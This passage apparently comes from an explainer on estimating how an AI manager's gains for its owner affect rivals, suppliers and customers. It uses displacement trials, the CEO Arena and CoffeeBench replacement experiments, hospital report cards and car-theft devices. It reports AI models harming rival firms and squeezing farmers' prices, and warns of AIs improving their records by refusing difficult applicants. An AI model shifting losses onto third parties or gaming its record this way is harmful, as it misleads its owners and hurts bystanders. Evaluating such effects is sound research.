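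Adding comparison spheres helps if the AI never affected the new ones. Suppose the nine damaged spheres are part of a comparison group of 900 and the other 891 are untouched. The average external effect shrinks from −35 to −0.35, and the estimate of private gain becomes almost exactly right. But the nine spheres have still lost 315 points between them, and an accurate estimate of the AI's gain for its owner doesn't reveal that loss.

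### Comparisons beyond the AI's reach

The most direct remedy is to find spheres that faced the same outside shock but were beyond the AI's influence. These might be firms in another country with different suppliers and customers. Suppose that in the harm case a group of such firms also started at 100 and ended at 95. Relative to them, the AI's sphere gained 15 and each of its nine neighbours lost 35. From this comparison the analyst can estimate both the private gain and the external effect, and can tell that the neighbours' results are the ones that need explaining.

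However, firms too far away to be harmed by the AI's actions often also escape the full shock that hit its market. If the shock was milder abroad and the distant firms ended at 100, the same calculation attributes to the AI a gain of 10 for itself and a loss of 40 for each neighbour. An analyst can compare several distant groups to see how much the estimates change, and can check whether each group responded to past shocks as the AI's market did.

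Even when the AI can affect every other sphere, some may be more exposed than others. Suppose the nine other firms no longer all end the year at 60, and their results depend on overlap, the share of their customers who could easily switch to the AI's firm. Firms with 50 percent overlap ended at 60, those with 30 percent at 74, and those with 10 percent at 88. Each additional 10 percentage points of overlap goes with a result 7 points lower. Extending the line to zero overlap gives 95, the analyst's estimate of how a firm would have done without the AI nearby.

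An analyst could grade exposure by distance, shared suppliers or trade instead. The estimate depends on the measure capturing how the AI affects others. A false rumour about the whole industry would hurt firms with no customers in common, and their losses would then look like the result of a bad year. Firms with more overlap might also share some other weakness, such as being in the same declining town. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013) provides a more formal version of this method for randomised experiments, including one on how effects on some people spread to their peers through a social network.

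### Randomising in two stages

An experimenter who can choose where to put AI managers can avoid much of this guesswork. In 2008, Hudgens and Halloran described a suitable design for trials in which people affect others in their own group but not people in other groups. The experimenter first randomly chooses which groups will receive the treatment, or how much of it, and then randomly chooses who receives it within each group. The untreated people then include some with treated neighbours and some without.

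To see how this works for an AI, imagine many separate markets, each with ten spheres like those in the example. The experimenter picks half of the markets at random and puts an AI in charge of one randomly chosen sphere in each. Reference managers run everything else. Chance decided which markets received an AI, so the markets without one show what would have happened in the others. If the AI behaves as in the harm row, the results are:

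| Effect | What the experimenter compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | AI's sphere with others in the same market | 110 − 60 = 50 |
| Indirect | Those others with spheres in markets without an AI | 60 − 95 = −35 |
| Total | AI's sphere with spheres in markets without an AI | 110 − 95 = 15 |
| Overall | All spheres in AI markets with all spheres elsewhere | 65 − 95 = −30 |

The total effect is the private gain, and the indirect effect is the external effect on each other sphere. An ordinary comparison within one market would give the direct effect, which equals the total effect minus the indirect effect, as in the bias formula. Multiplying the overall effect by the ten spheres in a market gives the system effect of −300.

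The design still requires an assumption about how far the effects travel. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes one called *partial interference*, meaning that units may affect each other within a group but not across groups. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* reports a health trial in Honduras that used villages as its groups. The researchers assumed that villages did not affect one another and that a household's outcome depended only on its own treatment and the proportion of treated households in its village. The second assumption would often fail for firms. If an AI-run shop undercuts the shop next door, the neighbour's outcome depends heavily on which nearby shops AIs run, not just on the proportion they run.

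### What French jobseekers lost

In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) used this design in a large French trial of help with finding a job. Earlier studies had mostly found that such help worked, but they had compared people who received it with people in the same labour market who did not. If the helped jobseekers simply reached vacancies first, the programme would have made the comparison group do worse. The trial set out to measure both the benefit to those who were helped and any harm to those who were not.

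The programme was for people under 30 with at least two years of higher education who had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. Private agencies gave each participant a caseworker, who was supposed to meet them every week and look for suitable vacancies. An agency received a quarter of its fee when someone enrolled, 40 percent when they signed a job contract for at least six months, and the rest if they were still employed six months later.

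The researchers sorted 235 local employment areas into 47 groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly assigned the areas to offer the programme to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of eligible jobseekers, with one area at each share. They then selected the jobseekers at random. Only those selected could enter the programme, and they were free to refuse. The main analysis covers 11,806 people who did not report having a job at the time of selection. Of the selected people in this sample, 43 percent took part.

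Eight months later, the researchers asked who had found a stable job, meaning a permanent contract or one of at least six months. In areas without the programme, 37.6 percent had found one. The differences below are in percentage points. "Weak markets" refers to people in areas with above-average unemployment who entered the trial from April 2008, and so were looking for work as the recession arrived.

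| | All | Weak markets | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, compared with unselected in the same areas | +2.5 | +6.6 | +1.5 |
| Unselected, compared with people in areas without the programme | −2.1 | −7.7 | −0.9 |
| Selected, compared with people in areas without the programme | +0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

The people selected for the programme were hardly better off than people in untouched areas. Most of their apparent advantage over their unselected neighbours came from the neighbours' losses. A conventional trial would have reported only the top row, which makes the programme look like a modest success.

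Selection had so little net effect partly because more than half of those selected never took part. They got no help and faced the same tougher competition as everyone else. To estimate what the programme did for actual participants, Crépon and colleagues had to assume that the extra competition would have hurt participants and non-participants equally. They also derived the bias formula in their own notation. For every 1,000 participants, it works out as:

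57 = 36 − (−21)

A comparison within treated areas would credit the programme with 57 extra stable jobs per 1,000 participants, but participants really gained only 36. The other 21 reflect the lower chances of the people they were compared with. There were about 2,300 untreated eligible jobseekers for every 1,000 participants, and at 21 per thousand they lost about 48 jobs. The net effect is therefore slightly negative, although Crépon and colleagues caution that the true figure could easily be zero. Spending €100,000 on the programme would have brought about ten extra people into work early if only the 57 are counted, but none once the losses are included.

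The gains had faded by twelve months, when neither the people selected for the programme nor those not selected differed noticeably from people in areas without it. Later surveys found no lasting benefit.

The evidence for displacement is weaker than these totals suggest. The −2.1 for the whole sample is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. The losses fell mainly on men, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain. They also did not find that losses grew as the share of people selected rose from 25 to 75 percent. But eligible graduates were only about 19 percent of young jobseekers on average, so this increase meant treating only about another 10 percent of the people competing for the same jobs, and any effect would be hard to detect.

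Grading exposure by occupation gave mixed results. For fixed-term contracts of six months or more, unselected jobseekers lost about 4 points in occupations where eligible graduates made up the largest share of competitors, against 1.3 points overall. For all stable jobs, the loss in those occupations was close to zero. The result for weak markets is more convincing, because the study's economic model predicted it. Helping one person search better mostly moves that person up the queue when employers have few jobs to fill, but can create additional matches when they are hiring freely. Other studies reached different conclusions about displacement, and an evaluation of a British programme for young unemployed people found no significant losses among those left out.

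If markets for customers work in a similar way, an AI's success is most likely to come from taking business from rivals during a slump, which is also when doing better than others looks most impressive. An AI that wins 100 orders in a growing market may be serving people who would otherwise have bought nothing, but in a shrinking market it has probably taken most of those orders from other sellers.

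The trial may also have missed some losses. Graduates presumably compete with jobseekers who were not eligible, and the researchers had no usable data on them. In their slides on the trial, *Job Placement and Displacement* (2012), they ask whether they chose the right labour market to study. They were more confident in the geographical boundaries, since only 17 percent of eligible young people who found a job had to move for it. If some of the harm did spread to the areas without the programme, the trial would have underestimated it.

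### When nothing is out of reach

All these remedies need somewhere that the AI does not affect. A local shop manager leaves most places unaffected, but an AI that trades in a world commodity market may affect every buyer through the price it helps to set. The same may be true when thousands of firms adopt copies of one model and compete in a single online marketplace. An experimenter can still randomise which firms receive the AI, but there is no second marketplace to use as an unaffected comparison.

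An evaluator could also use time instead of place, switching between the AI and the reference manager in randomly chosen weeks and comparing everyone's results. This works only if the AI's effects end soon after it is switched off, as the effect of a temporary price cut might. If the AI drives a rival into bankruptcy in its second week, the rival earns nothing in any later week, whoever is in charge. The AI's weeks and the reference manager's weeks then look equally bad for the rival, so the estimated harm is close to zero.

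Even without an untouched comparison, an analyst can sometimes narrow the answer down. Return to the ten spheres, and assume that they would all have ended the year at the same unknown level, *c*, under the reference manager. The AI's private gain is 110 − *c*, and its external effect on each other sphere is 60 − *c*. Their difference is 50 for every value of *c*, which is why the chart cannot settle the matter. The system effect does depend on *c*:

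(110 − *c*) + 9 × (60 − *c*) = 650 − 10*c*

The system effect is zero when *c* is 65. If the outside shock alone would have pushed all ten spheres below 65, the AI left them better off as a group. If it would have left them above 65, the AI made them worse off. The analyst may not need a precise estimate of *c* to tell which happened. Suppose records of earlier shocks of the same size suggest that *c* was between 85 and 100. The private gain is then between 10 and 25, and the system effect is between −200 and −350. Anywhere in that range, the AI helped its own sphere but did more harm than good overall.

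However, past shocks may be a poor guide to a new one, and the spheres may have responded to it differently. The alternative is to build a model of the market and rerun the same year with the reference manager in the AI's place. This gives a separate value of *c* for every sphere, but each value is only as reliable as the model's predictions of how rivals, customers and suppliers would have responded.

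## What happens to rivals when an AI manager is replaced in a simulated market?

In September 2026 Yan and colleagues reran a simulated market, CEO Arena, replacing each of eight AI models in turn. Two of the models improved their own firms' results by similar amounts but, on average, had opposite effects on their rivals' results.

### The market

Eight firms with identical cash and stock compete for 500 simulated days. They sell the same three products, from cheap to premium, to three groups of customers. Once a week, the AI managing each firm can consult its own records and public prices, then change its prices, stock orders, advertising, product development, customer support or capacity. It can't message rivals or see their accounts. The simulator clears the AI's conversation every week, so it has to rely on its own notes.

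The market offers about 690 chances of a sale a day, and each customer chooses among all the available offers or buys nothing. The probability of choosing a particular offer is:

P = e^v / (e^v₀ + the sum of e^v over all offers)

Here *v* is the offer's attractiveness, which depends on its price, quality, service and advertising, and *v₀* is the attractiveness of buying nothing. Suppose eight firms make one offer each, with e^v equal to 1 for every offer and e^v₀ equal to 2. Each firm then gets 10 percent of the customers, and 20 percent buy nothing. If one firm doubles its e^v to 2, its share rises to about 18 percent. Of the 8.2 percentage points it gains, 6.4 come from its rivals and 1.8 from people who would otherwise have bought nothing.

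A firm's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus the $516,000 it was worth at the start. A firm whose cash falls below zero goes bankrupt and stops trading.

### Matched replacement

The reference manager is a fixed policy called Rule, which never reacts to sales or rivals. It keeps the original prices, holds modest stocks and spends $175 a day on advertising, development, reliability and support. Yan and colleagues picked it from 24 candidate policies in a separate set of simulations. It lost $47,000 on average, but still did better than five of the eight AIs.

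For each AI, the study compared a market containing all eight AIs with one in which Rule took over that AI's firm. The other seven AIs kept their own firms but could behave differently. Both markets used the same random seed, a number that fixes chance events such as the timing of booms and slumps. There were nine line-ups, one with all eight AIs and eight with a replacement, and each was run under three seeds, for a total of 27 markets.

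Let B be the AI under test, R be Rule and A be any one of the seven rivals. *S* stands for a firm's score and *Y* for the sum of all eight scores, and the letter in brackets shows who runs B's firm. For a given seed:

private difference = S_B(B) − S_R(R)

directed external effect on A = S_A(B) − S_A(R)

market difference = Y(B) − Y(R)

The first line gives the private gain by comparing what B and Rule achieved with the same firm. The second gives the external effect on one rival by comparing how rival A did in the two markets. The market difference is the private gain plus the seven directed external effects, and it equals the system effect when the analyst counts only the eight firms.

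A directed effect can include other firms' responses. If B cuts its prices and a third firm responds with a larger cut, A's losses from both cuts count as B's effect on A. That is appropriate for deciding whether to keep B, since removing B would undo both cuts.

### Similar gains, different effects on rivals

The table gives averages over the three seeds, in thousands of dollars. The last column counts the seeds in which the eight firms together did better with the AI than with Rule.

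| AI | Private difference | Effect on all seven rivals | Market difference | Seeds with a positive market difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +116 | +350 | +467 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +132 | −221 | −90 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +23 | +134 | +157 | 2 of 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +14 | −98 | −84 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −53 | +109 | +56 | 2 of 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −55 | −518 | −573 | 0 of 3 |
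| Claude Sonnet 5 | −327 | −131 | −458 | 0 of 3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −460 | −180 | −640 | 0 of 3 |

OpenAI's Astra and Sol both beat Rule in all three seeds, by an average of $116,000 for Astra and $132,000 for Sol. The market as a whole was $467,000 better off with Astra than with Rule, but $90,000 worse off with Sol. An owner who looked only at the margins over Rule would rate Astra and Sol about equally and might slightly prefer Sol.

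Comparing each firm with its rivals would make the choice worse. By the bias formula for affected comparison groups, this comparison would put Sol's effect at about $163,000, because the average rival lost $32,000 to Sol. It would put Astra's at only $66,000, because the average rival gained $50,000.

The eight firms together lost money in all three AI-only markets, so Astra's positive market difference means that they lost less than they would have with Rule in its place.

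Of the four AIs that beat Rule, two helped their rivals and two harmed them, so Sol's result doesn't show that capable AIs generally succeed at their rivals' expense. DeepSeek V4 Pro did the most damage to rivals, $518,000 in total, while doing worse than Rule at running its own firm. Sonnet and Doubao also hurt both their own firms and their rivals. An AI's own results are therefore a poor guide to its effect on others, and we can't assume an AI is harmless because it performs badly.

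### How far the results hold up

Three seeds are few, and the averages conceal large differences between them. Using the same seed twice doesn't produce the same result either, because the AIs' decisions vary from run to run. Yan and colleagues therefore repeated all nine line-ups twice more with seed 11. Adding up their figures for individual rivals gives the total effect on the other seven firms in each comparison, again in thousands of dollars:

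| Comparison | Astra's effect on rivals | Sol's effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 11 | +366 | −333 |
| Seed 11, first repeat | −168 | −347 |
| Seed 11, second repeat | +313 | −320 |
| Seed 29 | +519 | +197 |
| Seed 47 | +167 | −528 |

Each AI's effect on its rivals changed direction once. Astra made its rivals do worse in the first repeat and better in the second, although both repeats used the same market and settings. Both differed slightly from the original run, because the researchers had changed how the software recovered from unfinished decisions and had lifted a weekly limit on how much text Astra and Sol could generate. Sol harmed its rivals by a steady amount with seed 11 but helped them with seed 29. These results don't support saying that Astra always helps its rivals or that Sol always harms them. The difference between the two AIs is better supported, because rivals did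 better with Astra than with Sol in all five comparisons, by between $179,000 and $698,000.

The choice of reference manager can also affect the result. Yan and colleagues ran a second set of replacements, with seed 11, in which the firm took no action for 500 days, keeping its initial prices and stock targets and spending nothing on advertising or support. For seven of the eight AIs, the market difference had the same sign as with Rule. Some of that agreement comes from using the same runs of the all-AI market in both calculations.

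Whether an AI manager helped or hurt its rivals could depend on which reference manager it was compared with. The two comparisons agreed in only five of eight cases, little better than chance. With this seed, Astra raised its rivals' combined score by $170,000 compared with Rule, but lowered it by $152,000 compared with the passive firm. The passive firm scored about $100,000 less than Rule in Astra's seat, so it was probably an easier competitor, and rivals lost that advantage when Astra took over. This can't be the whole explanation, because Doubao's effect changed in the opposite direction, from harmful compared with Rule to helpful compared with the passive firm. The market as a whole still did better with Astra than with either reference manager.

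The evidence is weakest for individual pairs. Eight AIs with seven rivals each make 56 directed effects. Yan and colleagues call one comparatively stable if its average over the five comparisons is larger than its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the five results vary. Only four pairs qualified:

- Astra helped DeepSeek V4 Flash.
- Astra helped DeepSeek V4 Pro.
- Sol harmed Sonnet.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro harmed Doubao.

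Even these four may be noise. If no AI affected any particular rival, and each pair's five results were independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, about 9 percent of the pairs, or five out of 56, would still pass. Yan and colleagues say that their criterion is descriptive and not a significance test. Results like these do not support a claim that one AI harmed one named firm.

### Why rivals might gain or lose

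Yan and colleagues propose that it matters both how many customers an AI attracts and how its rivals change their spending. Sol won 13,000 to 16,000 more customer orders than Rule did with the same firm, while Astra won only 6,000 to 7,000 more. In every seed, Sol also increased advertising more than Astra did.

Rivals sold less on average alongside either AI than alongside Rule. With Astra, their combined revenue was $437,000 lower, but they spent $793,000 less, so they ended up better off. With Sol, their revenue was $1,066,000 lower and they spent only $882,000 less, so they ended up worse off. Two-thirds of all the firms in the main runs finished with a loss, so many were probably spending more than their sales justified. Losing some customers could leave such a firm better off if it cut its spending as a result.

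The same pattern did not appear in every seed. With seed 47, rivals' revenue was higher with either AI than with Rule, but their spending rose much more alongside Sol.

For the four comparatively stable pairs, the researchers also read the AIs' private notes and checked them against what each firm did. Doubao copied DeepSeek V4 Pro's prices and sometimes offered further discounts, which may have reduced its profits. Sonnet spent more on product development when Sol was in the market. DeepSeek V4 Flash spent $150,000 to $320,000 less on innovation when Astra was in the market.

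With seed 11, DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared to cost Doubao $151,000, but nearly all of that was the resale value of unsold stock. Price-copying, though a plausible explanation, had little to do with the difference. When Rule replaced Pro, Doubao spent $469,000 on stock in a single day and went bankrupt four days later, but the unsold goods still counted towards its score. When Pro was present, Doubao survived longer, until day 304, but had almost no stock left to count when it failed.

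Yan and colleagues rightly call their explanations hypotheses, since they chose these pairs after seeing the results and all the other firms were adapting at the same time. An AI's notes record what it believed and planned, which may not explain why its results changed. A proper test would change one suspected cause and rerun the market. For example, the experimenters could hide Pro's prices from Doubao and see whether Doubao's losses disappeared.

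### What the market total leaves out

The market difference counts only sellers. If eight firms that each sell 1,000 units all raise their prices by $5 without losing a sale, the market total rises by $40,000, all of it paid by customers. Price-fixing could therefore look like a benefit to the market. Conversely, an AI that starts a price war may lower the total while leaving customers better off.

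Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their total is "not total social welfare". It leaves out what customers gained, which could affect the comparison between Astra and Sol. Firms run by Sol delivered about 29,800 units on average, against 23,300 for Astra, and some of Sol's extra customers presumably preferred its offer to anything else available. We can therefore say that sellers as a group did better with Astra, but not that the market served people better.

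The simulator also rules out several ways of doing harm. Suppliers never run short, so no AI can corner a supply that its rivals need. An AI can't spread false rumours to other firms because firms can't exchange messages. Firms can't borrow, so their failures don't hurt lenders. An AI that did no damage in CEO Arena could still do damage in any of these ways in a real market.

The researchers selected Rule in markets of nine firms but used it in markets of eight, without reducing the number of potential customers. Each firm therefore had 12.5 percent more potential customers to compete for, and a different fixed policy might have worked better in that setting. The researchers also haven't tested whether the results would hold under different assumptions about demand, delays or starting cash.

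### Other tests with several AIs

Researchers were measuring effects on bystanders before language models ran simulated firms. DeepMind's Melting Pot, described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), places a group of trained agents among unfamiliar ones in a range of games and scores the trained agents mainly by their average reward. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) suggests a secondary measure of whether the trained agents' arrival lowers the other agents' average reward, as a sign of how they might affect people. The combined reward of all the players would not work as a general score because it is always zero in zero-sum games.

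Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Market-Bench*, put 20 AI retailers in one market, where they bid for scarce stock and then set prices and wrote advertising slogans. Over six rounds, the four largest retailers' share of the market rose from 23 to 33 percent, and inequality between retailers tripled on one standard measure. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made a profit of about $36,600. But Zheng and colleagues did not rerun the market without Gemini, so we can't tell from their results how much of that profit other retailers would have earned in its absence.

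CoffeeBench covers more of the people who deal with a firm. In this simulation, by Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026), in *CoffeeBench*, two farmers, two roasters and two retailers trade coffee for 90 days. The AI under test runs Roaster A, and copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 run the other five firms. The headline score is Roaster A's income, but the researchers also report every firm's income and include two simple policies for comparison. One trades sensibly by fixed rules, and the other does nothing. That is enough to calculate the effect of a replacement. The figures are averages over three runs, in thousands of dollars, and some totals differ slightly because of rounding:

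| Who runs Roaster A | Roaster A | Both farmers | Roaster B | Both retailers | All six firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 22.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.4 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 26.0 | 54.3 |
| Fixed trading rules | 3.2 | 4.5 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 34.8 |
| Does nothing | −2.8 | 0.7 | 15.7 | 0.9 | 14.6 |

As in CEO Arena, the two leading AIs had similar results for their own firms but quite different effects on others. Compared with the fixed trading rules, Sonnet raised Roaster A's income by $12,700 but lowered the other five firms' combined income by $3,500. Astra raised Roaster A's income by $11,200 and the other firms' combined income by about $8,300.

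Sonnet's offers to farmers averaged 15 percent below their asking prices, and Sugiura and colleagues conclude that its lead was largely a transfer from these suppliers. They add that this tactic depends on the farmers having only two roasters to sell to, so it would probably work less well in a market with many buyers. The farmers' losses would not have appeared in a test that measured only the effect on the competing roaster.

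The result again depends on which manager Sonnet is compared with. Compared with a roaster that does nothing, Sonnet raised the other five firms' combined income by $10,700. But when Roaster A stopped trading, Roaster B earned $15,700 while the farmers and retailers earned almost nothing, so nearly any working business would seem to help the other firms by comparison. The trading rules are a fairer comparison, although their results varied a lot between runs. With either comparison, CoffeeBench's total leaves out the people who drink the coffee.

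A later replacement experiment, *Social Priors* (October 2026), tests a form of harm that CEO Arena excludes. Each group of five AI agents shares a lake for twelve months, and each agent aims to maximise its own long-term income from fishing. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double, up to a limit of 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills. If one takes 30 while the others still take 10, only 30 remain, and the lake starts the next month with 60.

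The researchers replaced one agent with either a prosocial or an antisocial version, then tracked the stock of fish, the replacement's catch and the average catch of its four peers. They found that changing a single agent altered the outcome for the group. Tracking the stock can reveal damage before anyone's income falls. If one agent overfishes, all five may have an excellent first month and then have far fewer fish to catch later.

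## How can insulation be told apart from skill?

Replacing an AI manager, as CEO Arena did, doesn't show whether the AI ran its firm well or only protected it. The two are hard to tell apart because foreseeing a shock and preparing for it is itself a skill. A manager who locks in her firm's fuel price a month before fuel doubles may have read the market better than anyone else. Or she may have locked in the price every year for twenty years, or acted on an unreliable tip that happened to be right.

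A more useful question is whether the advantage would remain in a firm without the same protection, in a calm year, or in a market where every firm took the same precautions.

### Exposure before the shock

Suppose an AI runs one of several delivery firms, all starting the year at 100, and the price of fuel doubles. Some firms have fixed-price contracts for part of their fuel and buy the rest at the market price. An analyst looks up how much each firm was buying at the market price just before the rise. The numbers are invented, and the other firms are spread evenly over the first three rows:

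| Share of fuel bought at the market price | Result at the end of the year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 56 |
| 80% | 64 |
| 60% | 72 |
| 20% (the AI's firm) | 93 |

Among the other firms, results are 4 points lower for each additional 10 percentage points of exposure. Extending that line to the AI firm's 20 percent exposure gives 88, the analyst's estimate of how an ordinary firm with the same contracts would have done. The other firms average 64, so the AI's firm is 29 points ahead. Its lower exposure predicts 24 of those points, leaving 5 unexplained.

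The analyst then finds out who arranged the contracts. If the firm was buying 50 percent of its fuel at the market price when the AI took over, it was already 30 percentage points less exposed than the average competitor, which accounts for 12 points of the lead. The AI cut exposure by another 30 percentage points, from 50 to 20, which accounts for 12 more:

29 = 12 inherited + 12 built + 5 unexplained

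The last 5 points could come from skill, luck or harm that affected all the other firms equally. The 12 built points count towards the AI's private gain only if the reference manager would have left the contracts as they were.

The date when exposure is measured matters because firms change their exposure once a shock arrives. If it is measured afterward, a bankrupt firm would look perfectly protected because it buys no fuel. The estimate of 88 is also uncertain, since no other firm had less than 60 percent exposure and the line may not stay straight below that. If the firms with more contracts were also better run, the line is too steep and the analyst has credited the contracts with some of the effect of good management.

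The problem is more serious if fuel suppliers could offer only a limited number of fixed-price contracts and the AI bought the last of them. The AI then caused some of its competitors' exposure, but the calculation would still count all 12 points as built insulation, even though part of that is harm elsewhere. The analyst therefore has to know why the other firms were exposed, as well as how exposed they were.

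### Patients whom surgeons avoided

Whoever runs a sphere can also reduce its exposure by choosing whom it serves. Imagine a hospital that operates each year on 800 low-risk patients, of whom 2 percent die, and 200 high-risk patients, of whom 20 percent die. It has 56 deaths a year, a rate of 5.6 percent. If the hospital stops accepting high-risk patients, its death rate falls to 2 percent without any improvement in its surgery. If 40 percent of the 200 people it turns away die without an operation, deaths among the original 1,000 rise from 56 to 96.

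Something similar may have happened when New York and Pennsylvania began to publish "report cards" on coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. New York began releasing death rates for each hospital in December 1990 and for each surgeon in 1992. Pennsylvania began releasing both in November 1992. The published rates were adjusted for how ill the patients were, but statisticians can adjust only for what they can observe, and a surgeon who has examined a patient often knows more. Earlier studies that credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements in care looked only at people who had the operation.

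Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, also looked at a wider group of patients. They used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to compare changes in the two states with changes in the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. One set of records covered about 970,000 bypass patients, and the other covered about 1.77 million people admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery. Surgeons can decline to do a bypass because it is usually planned, but heart attacks are emergencies, so hospitals have little choice about which patients arrive with one.

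The researchers also measured how ill patients were before treatment, using the amount hospitals had spent on each one in the previous year. Between 1990 and 1994, this figure fell by 7 percent for bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania and hardly changed for those elsewhere. For heart attack patients, it rose by 8 or 9 percent both in those states and elsewhere. Bypass patients in the two states had therefore become healthier as a group, even though older people with heart disease there had not. In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

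The report cards look successful if you count only bypass patients, whose death rate within a year of admission fell by about 1 percentage point. Heart attack patients as a whole did worse. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 0.5 points. Their death rate within a year may also have risen, by 0.45 points from a base of 33 percent, but the evidence for this is weak. Among patients who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, the share who returned with heart failure rose by about 2 points. Hospital spending rose for both healthier and sicker patients.

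How the report cards harmed sicker patients is less certain. In the main analysis, sicker heart attack patients were about as likely to have a bypass as before, and all the additional operations went to healthier patients. But sicker patients had fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens an artery with a small balloon, and waited longer for treatment. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became more cautious about any invasive procedure on very ill patients. The report cards also had some benefit, because more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. The study covers at most the first four years of the scheme, and the researchers note that the long-run effects could be better.

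One proposal is to score hospitals on everyone with an illness, instead of only those who had a particular operation. The same change would help with an AI that runs a lender, an insurer or a clinic. Its owner should count what happened to everyone who applied, because the AI can improve its record on accepted applicants by refusing the difficult ones.

### Calm years

The delivery firm's results in an ordinary year can help explain its 5 leftover points. Fixed-price fuel usually costs a little more than fuel at the market price, because the supplier charges for taking the risk. Suppose the average delivery firm ends a calm year at 100, and the additional contracts held by the AI's firm lower its result by 2 points. If the AI does nothing else unusual, its firm should end at 98. If it ends at 103, it is 5 points higher than expected, the same amount as in the year of the shock. Luck is unlikely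 to produce the same advantage in two such different years, so skill becomes a better explanation.

If the firm does end the calm year at 98, something else must account for the 5 points in the bad year. The AI may have been lucky or good in emergencies, or it may have harmed its competitors.

An owner can also use calm years to see what protection costs and judge whether the AI showed foresight. The contracts that the AI added itself, half of the difference between its firm and the average competitor, cost 1 point in a calm year and brought in 12 when fuel doubled. They pay for themselves over time if such a shock comes more often than about once in 13 years. If the AI had good evidence, before the fuel price moved, that shocks come about once in five years, buying the contracts was a sound decision and would have been sound even if the price had stayed flat. If the evidence pointed to one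 shock in fifty years, buying them was a poor bet, even though it paid off.

One shock is not enough to show that an AI can predict shocks. Over several, an AI with foresight should hold more protection before bad years than before calm ones, while one that is merely cautious will hold about the same amount all the time. The cautious AI may still be worth employing, but its owner shouldn't rely on it for forecasts.

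Good results in calm years don't rule out every kind of insulation. A hospital that turns away high-risk patients will report a low death rate with or without a crisis. The calm-year comparison can detect protection against an event that comes and goes, such as a rise in fuel prices. Selecting low-risk cases protects against risks that are always present, so the analyst has to look for it in the records of who applied and whom the AI accepted.

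### If everyone did the same

Protection can reduce the total damage or only shift it onto other people. For example, suppose a thief always steals ten of 100 parked cars a month. If ten owners fit visible locks, the thief leaves their cars alone and takes ten of the other 90, so the risk for an owner without a lock rises from 10 percent to about 11. Once all 100 owners have locks, the thief breaks ten of them and everyone's risk is back to 10 percent. The first ten owners had a real advantage, but it depended on other people not having locks.

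Thieves may steal less when stealing becomes harder, rather than switch to other targets. Research on Lojack, a radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars, suggests that this depends partly on whether thieves know which cars have it.

In the United States, installers hid Lojack in one of many possible places in a car and left no visible sign of it outside. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply where Lojack was available, while other crimes hardly changed. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of their work, reports that Boston's car theft rate fell by 50 percent after Lojack arrived, though other causes may have contributed. Ayres and Levitt estimate that every three devices installed in a central city prevented one theft a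 year. The device's owner and the owner's insurer received less than 10 percent of the total benefit, mostly because they were more likely to get the car back. Nearly all the rest came from reduced theft in the area, which helped everyone with a car.

Comparing cars with and without Lojack in the same city would miss this benefit, because thieves could not tell them apart and were equally likely to steal either.

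In Mexico, thieves did know which cars had Lojack. From 2001, Ford installed it free in certain new models sold in four states, and its dealers advertised this. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied thefts reported to insurers across the country from 1999 to 2004. Because thieves might have moved between states, he compared each group of cars with its own earlier record, allowing for trends in each state.

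Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48 percent, or about 119 a year. Thefts of the same models in states without the programme rose by 52 percent, or about 22 a year, so roughly 18 percent of the reduction was displacement. Displacement was greatest in the states nearest to the four with Lojack. In those nearby states, the risk for the same models rose by 156 percent. Gonzalez-Navarro thinks thieves were supplying a market for parts, which would explain why they looked for the same models elsewhere.

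He found no clear displacement to other models, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule it out. Other models in the four states had about 298 fewer thefts a year, with a standard error of 236, so the true change could have been a much larger fall or a rise bigger than the 119 thefts prevented. If the 18 percent is close to the total displacement, most of the protection did not depend on other owners going without the device, and it would still have been useful if every state had adopted it.

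### Higher levees

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the land behind it. The river can no longer spread over that land, so it rises higher elsewhere, especially on the opposite bank and upstream.

The US Army Corps of Engineers sets the permitted heights of levees on the Upper Mississippi. According to ProPublica's *New Model Shows Towns on the Wrong Side of an Illinois Levee*, the Corps found that 80 of the 205 miles of levees it surveyed were 2 to 4 feet too high. Local districts had often piled on sandbags during floods and never removed them. Residents of Pike County, Missouri, had long blamed their worsening floods on the Sny Island district across the river in Illinois.

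The Corps built a computer model of the river, and Jonathan Remo, a scientist who studies floods, ran it for the environmental group American Rivers. He simulated a flood as large as the one in 1993, once with the levees at their actual heights and once at their permitted heights, keeping the Corps' other settings. The raised levees spared some land behind the Sny more than 16 feet of water. They also raised the river in Pike County by between about half a foot and 1.7 feet compared with levees at the permitted heights, Remo told St. Louis Public Radio (*How overbuilt levees are raising flood risks in northeast Missouri*, 2018). His two runs amount to a replacement experiment, with the permitted levee as the reference manager.

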